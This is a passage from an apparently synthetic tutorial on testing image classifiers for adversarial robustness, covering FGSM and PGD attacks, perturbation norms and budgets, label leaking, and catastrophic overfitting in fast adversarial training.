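# Testing image classifiers with FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and Gaussian noise, and choosing how large the perturbations should be

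## Perturbing an image and measuring the change

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as the digits 0 to 9 or a thousand kinds of object. Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on test images it did not see in training, but this doesn't measure how it responds to small changes in those images. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues reported that changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice could turn a correct label into a wrong one. Researchers call such altered pictures adversarial examples and have since developed many methods for producing them.

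Four tests are standard. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) shifts all the pixels in a single step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that causes the classifier to make an error. In the Gaussian noise test, the tester adds random numbers to the pixels, without searching for a particular change, and counts the new errors.

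### Pixels, logits and gradients

A classifier receives an image as an array of numbers. A grey image of h by w pixels has h × w brightness values, and a colour image has three times as many, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. A perturbation, written δ, is an array of the same shape with mostly small entries, some positive and some negative. The tester adds it to the image x and runs the classifier on x + δ. Every value in the sum must stay within the range allowed for images, so a fully white pixel, for example, cannot be made brighter.

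Researchers often use three image datasets. MNIST, described in *The MNIST Database* by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, has 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing. Each is a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, which makes 784 values. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images in ten classes, from airplanes to trucks. Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, sets aside 10,000 of them for testing, 1,000 per class. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, which makes 3,072 values. ImageNet has photographs in 1,000 classes. They vary in size, so software has to convert them to a common format. For one standard network, the programming library PyTorch resizes each photograph and keeps the central 224 by 224 pixels. That leaves 150,528 values, 49 times as many as in a CIFAR-10 image.

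The network uses these values to compute a raw score for each class, called a logit, and the class with the highest logit becomes the label. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. For example, if a picture of a cat gets logits of 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 0.1 for truck, softmax gives probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The margin is the true class's logit minus the highest other logit, which is 1.0 here. The image is misclassified when the margin falls below zero.

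The loss is a single number that measures how badly the output fits the true label. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the true class. For the cat above, the loss is 0.42. If a perturbation lowered the cat's probability to 0.10, the loss would rise to 2.30.

In training, a developer works out how the loss responds to each of the network's weights and adjusts the weights to bring it down. A robustness tester leaves the weights alone and asks how the loss responds to each pixel value. The answer is the gradient with respect to the image, again an array of the image's shape, with one slope per value. Where the slope is 3, raising the value by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.03. For small perturbations these effects simply add up:

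loss(x + δ) ≈ loss(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Here g₁ to gₙ are the slopes. Anyone who has the gradient therefore knows which way to change each pixel to make the classifier do worse, at least for small changes. The gradient also takes little compute, since one forward pass and one backward pass through the network give all 150,528 slopes for an ImageNet image.

Getting the gradient this way requires the model's weights. Attacks that use the weights are called white-box attacks, and they include the standard forms of FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner. A black-box attacker sees at most the model's outputs. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, justify assuming a white-box attacker by Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule from cryptography that a defender should not count on keeping the method secret. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the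 Robustness of Neural Networks*, also point out that someone who can only query a model can train a substitute, attack the substitute, and use the resulting images against the original. A model that withstands all white-box attackers also withstands less informed ones, but a model that withstands less informed attackers may not withstand white-box ones. A failed white-box attack does not prove that a model is robust, because some models have gradients that are useless to an attack although damaging perturbations still exist (gradient masking).

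### The size of a perturbation

To call a perturbation small, a tester needs a way to boil thousands of entries down to one number. A norm does this. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes:

L∞ = max |δᵢ|

L2 = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

In a grey image of four pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, the perturbation (0.02, −0.04, 0, 0.04) has an L∞ norm of 0.04. Its squares add up to 0.0036, so its L2 norm is 0.06. Putting all the change into one pixel, (0.06, 0, 0, 0), keeps the L2 norm at 0.06 but raises the L∞ norm to 0.06. Changing every pixel by 0.04, in either direction, gives an L∞ norm of 0.04 and an L2 norm of 0.08. An L∞ limit of 0.04 would therefore allow this last perturbation and exclude the one-pixel change, while an L2 limit of 0.06 would do the opposite.

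A test's budget, written ε, is the largest perturbation it allows, measured in a stated norm. An L∞ budget doesn't limit how many values change, so its L2 equivalent grows with the size of the image. If all n values change by ε, the L2 norm is ε times the square root of n. An L2 figure therefore means little unless the dataset is stated. With ε at 8/255, a common choice for CIFAR-10, the L2 norm is 0.88 on MNIST, 1.74 on CIFAR-10 and 12.2 on ImageNet.

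Two other norms are L0, which counts the changed values (for colour images, some researchers count changed pixels instead), and L1, which adds up the sizes of the changes. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, test models under L0, L1, L2 and L∞, and warn that a model can hold up well against small changes spread over the whole picture but be much weaker against a few large ones. None of these norms measures what a person sees, as Carlini and Wagner concede. For example, brightening a whole picture evenly by 8/255 looks different from speckling it with changes of plus and minus 8/255, but both changes have the same L∞ norm and, if no value hits the end of its range, the same L2 norm.

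### One budget on three pixel scales

The budget is written as 8/255 because image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, while attack software mostly works on a scale from 0 to 1. A budget of 8 steps of brightness on the first scale is 8/255, or about 0.0314, on the second. Torchattacks, a library of ready-made attacks, requires images in the range 0 to 1 and sets ε for PGD to 8/255 by default.

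The third scale belongs to the network. Many models expect normalised input, which means that the software subtracts a mean from each value and divides by a standard deviation, separately for red, green and blue. For the ImageNet network mentioned above, PyTorch uses means of 0.485, 0.456 and 0.406 and standard deviations of 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225. The mean drops out when one takes the difference between the perturbed image and the original, so only the division affects the budget:

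8/255 ÷ 0.229 ≈ 0.137 (red)

8/255 ÷ 0.224 ≈ 0.140 (green)

8/255 ÷ 0.225 ≈ 0.139 (blue)

Normalisation thus turns one budget into three slightly different ones, one for each colour channel. Testers can avoid this by treating normalisation as the model's first layer. In *Examples*, from the documentation for Foolbox, another attack library, the user declares that pixel values run from 0 to 1 and passes the means and standard deviations along with the model, so the attack and its budget stay on the 0-to-1 scale. A tester who instead applies 0.0314 directly to normalised values uses less than a quarter of the intended budget. All budgets and distances below are on the 0-to-1 scale unless stated otherwise.

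### What a tester can ask

A tester can ask how often the model errs when the pixels change at random, or whether any small change at all would make it err. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) puts the difference into formulas. Robustness to corruption is an average: draw a corruption c from some set, apply it to a test image, and find the probability that the label is still right. Adversarial robustness replaces the average with a minimum, the lowest accuracy that any δ within a budget can bring about. (Read literally, the paper's formula picks one δ for all images. The attacks here pick a fresh one for each image, which is harsher.)

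Testing with random noise and searching for adversarial examples can give very different results. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails one time in a billion. A tester who tries a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing even one failure, and will probably conclude that the system never fails. An attacker who searches for the failure may find it quickly. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) argues from theory and experiment that adversarial examples and errors under random noise are two manifestations of the same phenomenon. If so, a model's performance under noise gives some information about how close its errors are to the original image, but it can't replace searching for them.

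A few hundred or a few thousand random draws give a decent estimate of a perturbation's average effect. The worst case is harder to measure because nobody can try every perturbation. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust models, that calculating it exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, meaning that no efficient general method is known. Testers therefore run attacks, but an attack can only show that a damaging perturbation exists. If it finds none, there may be none, or the attack may have been too weak.

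An attacker wants a wrong label and a small perturbation, and the two pull against each other. Hence two ways of posing the worst-case question, which Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, use to sort attacks into families, a division that *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) repeats. A fixed-budget attack holds the size at or below ε and does as much damage as it can. A minimum-norm attack insists on an error and makes the perturbation as small as it can. Carlini and colleagues give each version a formal definition. For a fixed budget it is the worst-case loss,

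E( max L(f(x′), y) ), with the maximum over all x′ such that D(x, x′) < ε

where f is the model, y the true label, L the loss, D the distance (usually a norm of x′ − x), and E the average over images. For the other version it is the mean minimum distance,

E( min D(x, x′) ), with the minimum over all x′ that the model gets wrong

Testers usually report robust accuracy rather than the worst-case loss. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack at a stated perturbation budget.

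If the exact minimum distance to an error were known for each test image, robust accuracy could be calculated at any budget. For example, if five images have minimum distances of 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.09, the model already misclassifies the first one without any perturbation. At a budget of 0.03, two of the five distances exceed the budget, so robust accuracy is 40%. At 0.06, only one does, so it is 20%. The mean minimum distance is 0.034 and the median is 0.02. Scionis and colleagues build their curves of robust accuracy against budget this way, by counting the images whose distance exceeds the budget ε. Real attacks may find an error farther away than the nearest one, which makes the measured distances too large and robust accuracy too high. A weak attack run at a fixed budget also overstates robust accuracy, because it misses errors within that budget.

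The tester must also say which errors count. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular one, such as labeling a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The nearest wrong label is never farther from the image than a chosen one, so targeted distances come out larger and should not be compared with untargeted ones. Carlini and Wagner ran only targeted attacks and reported three versions: a random wrong class, the easiest wrong class, and the hardest. The easiest-class version is equivalent to an untargeted test, but slower and often more accurate. To save time on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, they tried 100 random targets per image.

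Trying target labels one by one can help even if the tester doesn't care which wrong label the classifier gives. Carlini and colleagues explain that many untargeted attacks lower the true class's score, while targeted attacks raise another class's score and sometimes find errors that untargeted attacks miss.

The four tests then fall into place as follows.

| Test | Question | The tester sets | The tester gets |
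|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | How much damage can one gradient step do within a fixed budget? | ε, usually in L∞ | Robust accuracy at ε |
| PGD | How much damage can many steps do within a fixed budget? | ε, in L∞ or L2 | Robust accuracy at ε |
| Carlini-Wagner | How far away is the nearest error? | The norm, most often L2 | A distance for each image |
| Gaussian noise | How often does the model err under random change? | Sigma, the standard deviation of the noise | Accuracy at that sigma |

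### Why testers keep to norms

Someone attacking a real system need not stay within an L∞ budget and might instead rotate the picture, recolour it, or swap it for a different one. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge this and call the norm-bounded setting "highly limited", but they still defend it, first because it is exact. A claim such as "this model keeps its labels under any L2 change below 0.5" specifies which changes are permitted, so one counterexample refutes it, whereas a general claim of robustness is too vague to refute.

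They also argue that a model that fails a norm-bounded test will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers, although passing one does not show that it is safe from them. Croce and colleagues likewise call robustness to small norm-bounded changes necessary but not sufficient. The inference from failure is strongest when the realistic attacker can make every change the norm-bounded one can, and others too, as when uploading a doctored file to a content filter. It is weaker when the attacker can only stick tape on a road sign and cannot control single pixels in the camera's image. Even then, the test can be worth running for reasons unrelated to attackers. Carlini and colleagues list two: finding the worst that unforeseen randomness could do to a system, and measuring how far machine vision still is from human vision, which such small changes rarely disturb.

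All of this assumes that the perturbation doesn't change the image's true label. If the perturbation is large enough to turn a 3 into an 8, a classifier that answers "8" is correct, but the test counts its answer as an error.

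## The fast gradient sign method

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel value by ε in a single step, in the direction that raises the loss. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced it because the search that Szegedy and colleagues used the year before was too slow to produce attacked images throughout training.

### The best move in one step

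FGSM treats the linear approximation of the loss as exact and makes its sum of slopes times changes, g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ, as large as the budget allows. The budget limits each value separately, so one can maximise the terms one by one. A positive slope calls for a change of +ε and a negative slope for −ε. Either way, the term comes to ε times the size of the slope. For the whole image this gives

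x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J)

Here J is the loss, ∇J is its gradient with respect to the image, and sign replaces each component gᵢ of the gradient with +1 or −1 (or 0 if the component is zero). The predicted rise in the loss is ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|), which is ε times the L1 norm of the gradient.

Suppose the loss has slopes of 3, −0.5 and 0.001 with respect to three pixel values, and each value can change by at most 0.01. The perturbation is (0.01, −0.01, 0.01), and the predicted rise in loss is 0.03 + 0.005 + 0.00001. The third change adds almost nothing, but omitting it would not allow larger changes to the other pixels, because an L∞ limit applies to each pixel separately. An L2 limit applies to all the changes combined, so the best single step is proportional to the gradient, ε · ∇J / ‖∇J‖₂, and most of the change goes to the pixels with the steepest slopes. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*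 (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) lists this among several one-step variants.

### How tiny changes add up

The simplest case is a linear classifier with two classes. It multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and picks one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. No approximation is involved here, so FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation in the budget. It moves every value by ε against the sign of its weight, and the score falls by

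ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁

If the weights have an average size of m and the image has n pixel values, the score falls by ε × m × n. The fall therefore grows with the number of pixel values, even though the budget per pixel, ε, stays the same.

Suppose such a classifier takes images of CIFAR-10 size, has 3,072 weights that are each either 0.01 or −0.01, and gives a clean image a score of 0.1205. The L1 norm of the weights is 30.72. Changing every value by 1/255 against the sign of its weight lowers the score by 30.72/255, or about 0.12047, and leaves about 0.00003. The label flips once ε exceeds 0.1205/30.72, which is just over 1/255. In a stored image, where brightness comes in whole steps, moving 3,071 values by one step and the last one by two would flip the label, and nobody would see the difference. The effects of random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out.

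With weights of the same size, a change of 1/255 per value would shift the score by only 0.03 on an MNIST image but by 5.9 on an ImageNet image. (The growth is slower if the weights shrink as the images get larger.)

Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on logistic regression, a linear model, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on clean images to 99% at ε = 0.25. They suspected that neural networks have the same weakness, because developers deliberately build them from parts that behave almost linearly, which makes them easier to train. If a network is close to linear around an image, a step worked out for a linear model should cause errors in the network too. Earlier explanations had attributed adversarial examples to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks.

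### Running the attack

For each test image, the tester goes through six steps:

1. Run the model on the image x and compute the loss for the true label.
2. Run one backward pass to get the slope for every pixel value.
3. Replace each slope by its sign and multiply by ε.
4. Add the result to x.
5. Clip the sum to the valid range, so that values below 0 become 0 and values above 1 become 1.
6. Run the model on the clipped image and check the label.

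The signs of the gradient don't depend on ε, so testing ten budgets takes one gradient computation per image, plus one forward pass per image for each budget.

Clipping cancels some of the changes, such as any that would darken a black MNIST pixel. The clipped perturbation is still the best one for the linearised loss, because each value has moved as far in the direction that increases the loss as the perturbation limit and the valid pixel range allow.

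A targeted version computes the loss for a chosen wrong label and subtracts the step instead of adding it, which makes that label more likely. Kurakin and colleagues often chose the label with the lowest predicted probability.

### The first results

Goodfellow and colleagues attacked three undefended models. One was a softmax classifier, a linear model with ten classes. The other two were maxout networks, in which each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions.

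| Model and dataset | ε | Error rate under FGSM | Average confidence in the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier, MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network, MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network, preprocessed CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

On MNIST, the maxout network made fewer errors than the linear classifier but assigned higher confidence to its wrong answers. A system that rejects low-confidence answers would therefore have accepted most of the maxout network's errors.

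These budgets are large by later standards. On MNIST, 0.25 is almost 64 of the 255 brightness steps, which the researchers justified by noting that the digits are nearly pure black and white. The CIFAR-10 budget of 0.1 applies to preprocessed values rather than the 0-to-1 scale. Those values had a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so the budget was about a fifth of a standard deviation.

Later undefended networks did no better against FGSM. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes an MNIST network whose accuracy fell from 99.2% on clean images to 6.4% under FGSM at ε = 0.3.

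### When one step is enough

FGSM uses the gradient computed at the original image. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) points out that FGSM is guaranteed to find the worst perturbation if the gradient is the same everywhere within the budget. If the gradient changes, FGSM may move a pixel in a direction that no longer raises the loss. Multi-step attacks such as PGD recompute the gradient after each step.

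The loss gradient can change more within a larger perturbation budget. In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) ran FGSM and 20-step PGD on a small undefended MNIST network with a clean accuracy of 98.63%.

| ε | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 97.67% | 97.58% | 0.09 |
| 0.05 | 95.03% | 93.90% | 1.13 |
| 0.10 | 84.62% | 75.14% | 9.48 |
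| 0.15 | 60.20% | 32.47% | 27.73 |
| 0.20 | 27.89% | 6.02% | 21.87 |
| 0.30 | 1.72% | 0.41% | 1.31 |

At a perturbation size of 0.02, FGSM and PGD are almost equally effective. At 0.15, a tester who ran only FGSM would measure almost twice the accuracy the model has under PGD. The gap closes at 0.30 only because the model has very little accuracy left under either attack.

On ImageNet the slopes change much sooner. Kurakin and colleagues found that FGSM caused errors on about 63% to 69% of images whether ε was 2/255 or 32/255. A larger ε allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so the worst case cannot get milder as ε grows. Since a sixteenfold increase brings hardly any new errors, the single step is probably going past the damaging perturbations. Their targeted attacks support this. At ε = 16/255, one step towards the least likely label left an undefended network with 29.5% accuracy,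 while many small steps left it with 0.7%.

### Label leaking

Developers can also use FGSM for adversarial training, in which they attack images during training and teach the model to label them correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues trained an MNIST network on a mixture of clean and FGSM images, and its error rate under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Later work showed that such a figure can make a defence look more successful than it is.

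Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on FGSM images and tested it with FGSM. It labelled 76.6% of clean images correctly, but 88.7% of images attacked with a perturbation size of 8/255. They called this rise in accuracy label leaking. The attacker uses the true label to compute the loss, so the pattern of plus and minus signs in the perturbation depends on that label. One-step patterns are regular enough for a network to learn to recognise them and work out the label from the perturbation instead of the picture.

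They therefore advised testers to use the model's predicted label instead of the true label. This helps only on images that the model already misclassifies. When the model classifies the clean image correctly, the predicted label is the true label, so the perturbation is unchanged and can still reveal the true label. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even where the attack never used true labels, and describes it as a natural result of training on one-step attacks.

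Avoiding label leaking doesn't make a model robust either. Kurakin and colleagues trained another network on one-step attacks towards the least likely label, and it showed no leaking. At 8/255, it kept 74.5% accuracy under the attack it had trained on but only 3.0% under the many-step version, compared with 1.8% for an undefended network.

### Catastrophic overfitting

FGSM training can work for a while and then fail suddenly, which Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) called catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free*. They trained a CIFAR-10 model with plain FGSM at 8/255, and its accuracy was 85.18% on clean images and 0.00% under PGD. When they started each training attack from a random point within the budget and took a step of 10/255, accuracy under PGD rose to 46.06%, but with a step of 16/255 it was zero again.

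Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked such a collapse during training. Around the 23rd epoch (an epoch is one pass through the training images), accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. They also measured the cosine of the angle between the gradient at each image and the gradient at a random point nearby. This cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way, and it dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. The model had become so nonlinear around its training images that the gradient at an image was almost useless for predicting the gradient a short distance away. FGSM assumes that the loss is close to linear near the image, so accuracy under FGSM rose because that assumption had failed rather than because the model had become robust.

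The random start was only a partial remedy. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it worked for perturbations up to 9/255 and failed completely at 10/255. They also showed that the randomness itself hardly matters. A random start makes the perturbations shorter on average, and plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 did about as well (45.35%, against 45.60% with a random start, both stopped early). *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that a random start only delayed the collapse from the 20th epoch to the 70th.

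Researchers still disagree about the cause of catastrophic overfitting. *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2023) links it to label leaking, in which the perturbation contains information about the label and eventually dominates the prediction. The evidence comes from attacks that use randomly assigned labels, which separate the information in the perturbation from the information in the image. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likewise treats the perturbation as a trigger, similar to the hidden marks that make a sabotaged model give a particular answer.

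Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, looks instead at the weights to explain why training does not undo the damage. Pan saved a model's weights every 100 batches, kept a running average of them, and measured loss and accuracy along the path from the average to the collapsed weights. The model lost 69% to 77% of its accuracy under PGD, but the training loss changed by no more than 7.5%, so training had almost nothing to push the weights back. This explanation is compatible with the trigger accounts, since a model that uses the perturbation to predict labels would also have a low training loss.

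Clean accuracy does not reveal the collapse, since it rose from 73% to 80% during the one Pan recorded. A weak attack with several steps can be just as misleading, as accuracy under three steps of 2/255 climbed to 86% while ten-step PGD was breaking the model. Running FGSM at several budgets is more useful. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) found that a collapsed model trained at 8/255 did badly under FGSM at 2/255 but well at 6/255. The paper calls this epsilon overfitting, and a tester who tried only the training budget would have missed it.

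### What FGSM is still good for

FGSM remains a useful first test because it takes little compute. If it breaks a model, the model is not robust at that budget. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) uses FGSM as the main gradient-based test within a broader security score, and describes resistance to it as "one attack surface, not the complete picture".

FGSM is also useful against models whose weights the attacker cannot read. Kurakin and colleagues attacked one ImageNet network at 16/255 and tested the successful images on a second copy they had trained separately. The second network was also fooled by 56% of the FGSM images, but by only 13% of those from the many-step attack towards the least likely label, possibly because that attack fits its perturbations too closely to one set of weights.

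FGSM's most active use is probably fast adversarial training. Wong and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model to 45% accuracy under PGD in six minutes, while PGD training with the same speed-ups took 17. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) compared more than twenty training methods, most of them built on single-step attacks. They tested the resulting models with PGD and AutoAttack, a standard set of stronger attacks, but not with FGSM. On CIFAR-10, the best single-step method reached 50.1% under AutoAttack after 49 minutes of training, and the best PGD-trained model reached 50.5% after 117 minutes. Plain FGSM training reached only 37.3%, so the good results depend on additions researchers have made since 2014.

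Finally, FGSM is a baseline that a stronger attack should beat. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), a study of cybersecurity classifiers that work on tabular data rather than images, PGD at first did less damage than FGSM because its step size was too small. Ten steps of 0.01 could change a value by at most 0.10, while FGSM could change it by 0.30 in one step. PGD overtook FGSM when the step size reached 0.05. Without the FGSM result for comparison, readers could have mistaken the weakness of the PGD attack for robustness in the classifiers.

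### Why passing is weak evidence

FGSM tries only one perturbation per image, so it can greatly overstate robust accuracy, even for a model with a genuine defence. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on PGD attacks and measured 56.1% accuracy under FGSM at 8/255, but 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD.

Some models pass because gradient masking leaves FGSM with no gradient to use. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) describes a type of network, RS-NN, whose accuracy under FGSM hardly changed as ε grew. The network was so confident in its correct answers that the loss and its gradient were zero. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM returned the original image and the test measured clean accuracy again.

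Mądry and colleagues give another example of how testing only with FGSM can overstate a classifier's robustness. An earlier paper had reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, but at any ε above 0.5 an attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than chance.

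## Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes small steps and recomputes the gradient before each one, so it can change direction as the gradient changes. The method comes from optimisation, where people use it to minimise a function under a constraint. An attacker uses it to minimise the negative of the loss, which is why a method called "descent" increases the loss.

### The algorithm

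With an L∞ budget, a tester attacks an image x as follows:

1. Add a random number between −ε and ε to every pixel value, and clip the result to the valid range.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every value by the step size α in the direction given by the sign of its slope.
4. Project: if a value now differs from the original by more than ε, move it back to the nearest value the budget allows.
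5. Clip to the valid range again.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a chosen number of times, and check the label.
7. Restart from a new random point as often as compute allows. Count the image as an error if any of the runs produces a wrong label.

Steps 2 to 5 amount to

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇J(xₜ)) )

where Π stands for the projection and the clipping.

For example, with ε = 8, a pixel with a value of 100 on the 0-to-255 scale can range from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 105 and the slope there is positive, the first step of α = 2 takes it to 107. The second would take it to 109, so the projection returns it to 108, where it stays as long as the slope is positive. If changes in other pixels then make the slope negative, the pixel moves down by 2 per step and reaches 92 after eight such steps. FGSM would compute the slope only once, at 100, and move the pixel straight to 108 or 92.

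An L2 budget needs a different step and a different projection. The step follows the gradient itself, scaled to length α, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation if it has become too long:

δ ← δ + α · ∇J / ‖∇J‖₂

δ ← δ · ε / ‖δ‖₂, if ‖δ‖₂ > ε

For example, if the budget is 0.5 and the perturbation has grown to a length of 0.625, the projection multiplies every entry by 0.8. Clipping comes last, and it cannot push the perturbation over the budget because it only moves values towards the original image.

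An attack of 20 steps with 10 restarts takes 200 times as many gradient computations as FGSM. Testers can avoid some of these computations by dropping an image as soon as one run gets it misclassified.

### The attacker's problem inside the developer's

Mądry and colleagues wrote attack and defence as a single problem:

min over θ of E( max over δ in S of J(θ, x + δ, y) )

Here θ stands for the network's weights and S for the set of allowed perturbations. The attacker solves the inner maximization problem by finding the perturbation with the highest loss, and the developer solves the outer minimization problem by finding weights that keep this highest loss low. Problems of this form go back to the statistician Abraham Wald. Someone testing a finished model keeps θ fixed and solves only the inner problem.

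If training brought the inner maximum close to zero for every image, no allowed perturbation could fool the network, whatever method produced it. But the loss has many local maxima, points where any small change to the image lowers the loss, and a gradient attack may stop at a poor one. Earlier researchers had concluded that finding the inner maximum was intractable and settled for linear approximations such as FGSM.

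Mądry and colleagues tested how much PGD's starting point matters. For a few MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, they ran PGD from 100,000 random points within the budget until the loss stopped rising. The final losses were close together, with no outliers, for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. But the runs reached different maxima, which were about as far apart as random points within the budget, with angles close to 90 degrees between them. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much higher losses than PGD, so a network that resists PGD should resist all such attacks.

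They conceded that isolated, much higher maxima might exist. Later work showed that runs can reach similar losses without finding the maximum loss. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) attacked networks from the 2017 work with an improved version of PGD, which reached higher losses than PGD did with any of seven fixed step sizes.

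Mądry and colleagues used Danskin's theorem for the developer's half of the problem. It implies that computing the gradient for the weights at the worst perturbation and following it downhill reduces the worst-case loss, which justifies adversarial training with PGD. The theorem assumes smooth functions and exact maxima, which neural networks and PGD do not provide, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily in the experiments. The exception was very small networks, which failed to learn when trained against PGD and gave every image the same label.

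### The 2017 results

The CIFAR-10 network was trained on attacks of 7 steps of size 2/255, and the hardest test used 20 steps of the same size. On MNIST the step size was 0.01.

| Dataset and budget | Attack | Gradient computations per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | None | 0 | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | FGSM | 1 | 56.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | PGD, 7 steps | 7 | 50.0% |
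| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | PGD, 20 steps | 20 | 45.8% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | None | 0 | 98.8% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 93.2% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 91.8% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 800 | 90.4% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 2,000 | 89.3% |

For a given dataset, every row uses the same perturbation budget, so the differences between attacks come only from the attacker's compute. On MNIST, the error rate was 6.8% under the single 40-step run and 10.7% under the longest attack. The restarts had an effect even though their final losses were similar, presumably because a small difference in loss can change the predicted label when the margin is close to zero.

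Access to the weights mattered more than the number of steps. When Mądry and colleagues computed the 7-step attack on a separately trained copy of the CIFAR-10 network, the original network kept 64.2% accuracy, compared with 50.0% when the attack used its own weights. When the copy was trained only on clean images, the original kept 86.0%, almost its clean accuracy.

### Step size, steps and restarts

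The step size α times the number of steps is the farthest that a pixel can move. This product must be at least ε for a pixel that starts at its original value to reach its limit. If it is smaller, PGD may do less damage than FGSM, as happened in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*. That paper recommends setting α to ε divided by the number of steps, which is the bare minimum. A pixel then reaches its limit only if its slope never changes sign, so PGD cannot correct a wrong move and still reach the limit. After a random start, a pixel may also have to move from one limit to the other, a distance of 2ε.

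A common rule therefore sets the step size α to 2.5ε divided by the number of steps. For ε = 8/255 and 20 steps, this gives 1/255. The 20-step test on CIFAR-10 in 2017 used 2/255, so the steps added up to 40/255, or 5ε. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) also allows 5ε, with 20 steps of ε/4. On MNIST, 40 steps of 0.01 add up to 0.4 for a budget of 0.3. This is enough to cross the allowed range of most pixels, because they are black or white and clipping leaves them a range only 0.3 wide.

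Steps can also be too long. At α = 2ε, every step moves each pixel with a nonzero gradient to one of its two limits, so the attack never tries the values in between. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) compares six step sizes from ε to ε/75 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, over 150 steps. On average, ε/10 worked best for L∞, while ε/4 was best or close to best for L2. In a version of PGD with momentum, Croce and Hein found that ε/4 did slightly better on average than ε/10 or 2ε, but the best choice varied by model, and 2ε was best on a few. They suspect that the defences in those few models had made the gradients unreliable, so moving almost at random worked better than following them.

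A tester who attacks an unfamiliar model should try at least two step sizes, then raise the number of steps until robust accuracy stops falling. The number of steps alone is a poor measure of an attack's strength. Croce and Hein found that the loss levelled off after a few steps with most fixed step sizes. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, the loss also stopped rising before the 20th step. A flat loss curve shows that more steps of the same attack will add little, but an attack with another step size or loss function may still find more errors.

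Restarts help with images on which PGD succeeds only occasionally. If one run has a 5% chance of producing an error on some image, 20 runs have a 64% chance of producing at least one. The restarts only help if the tester keeps the worst result for each image. Averaging accuracy over the 20 runs would give the same figure as a single run, apart from chance variation.

### Automatic step sizes

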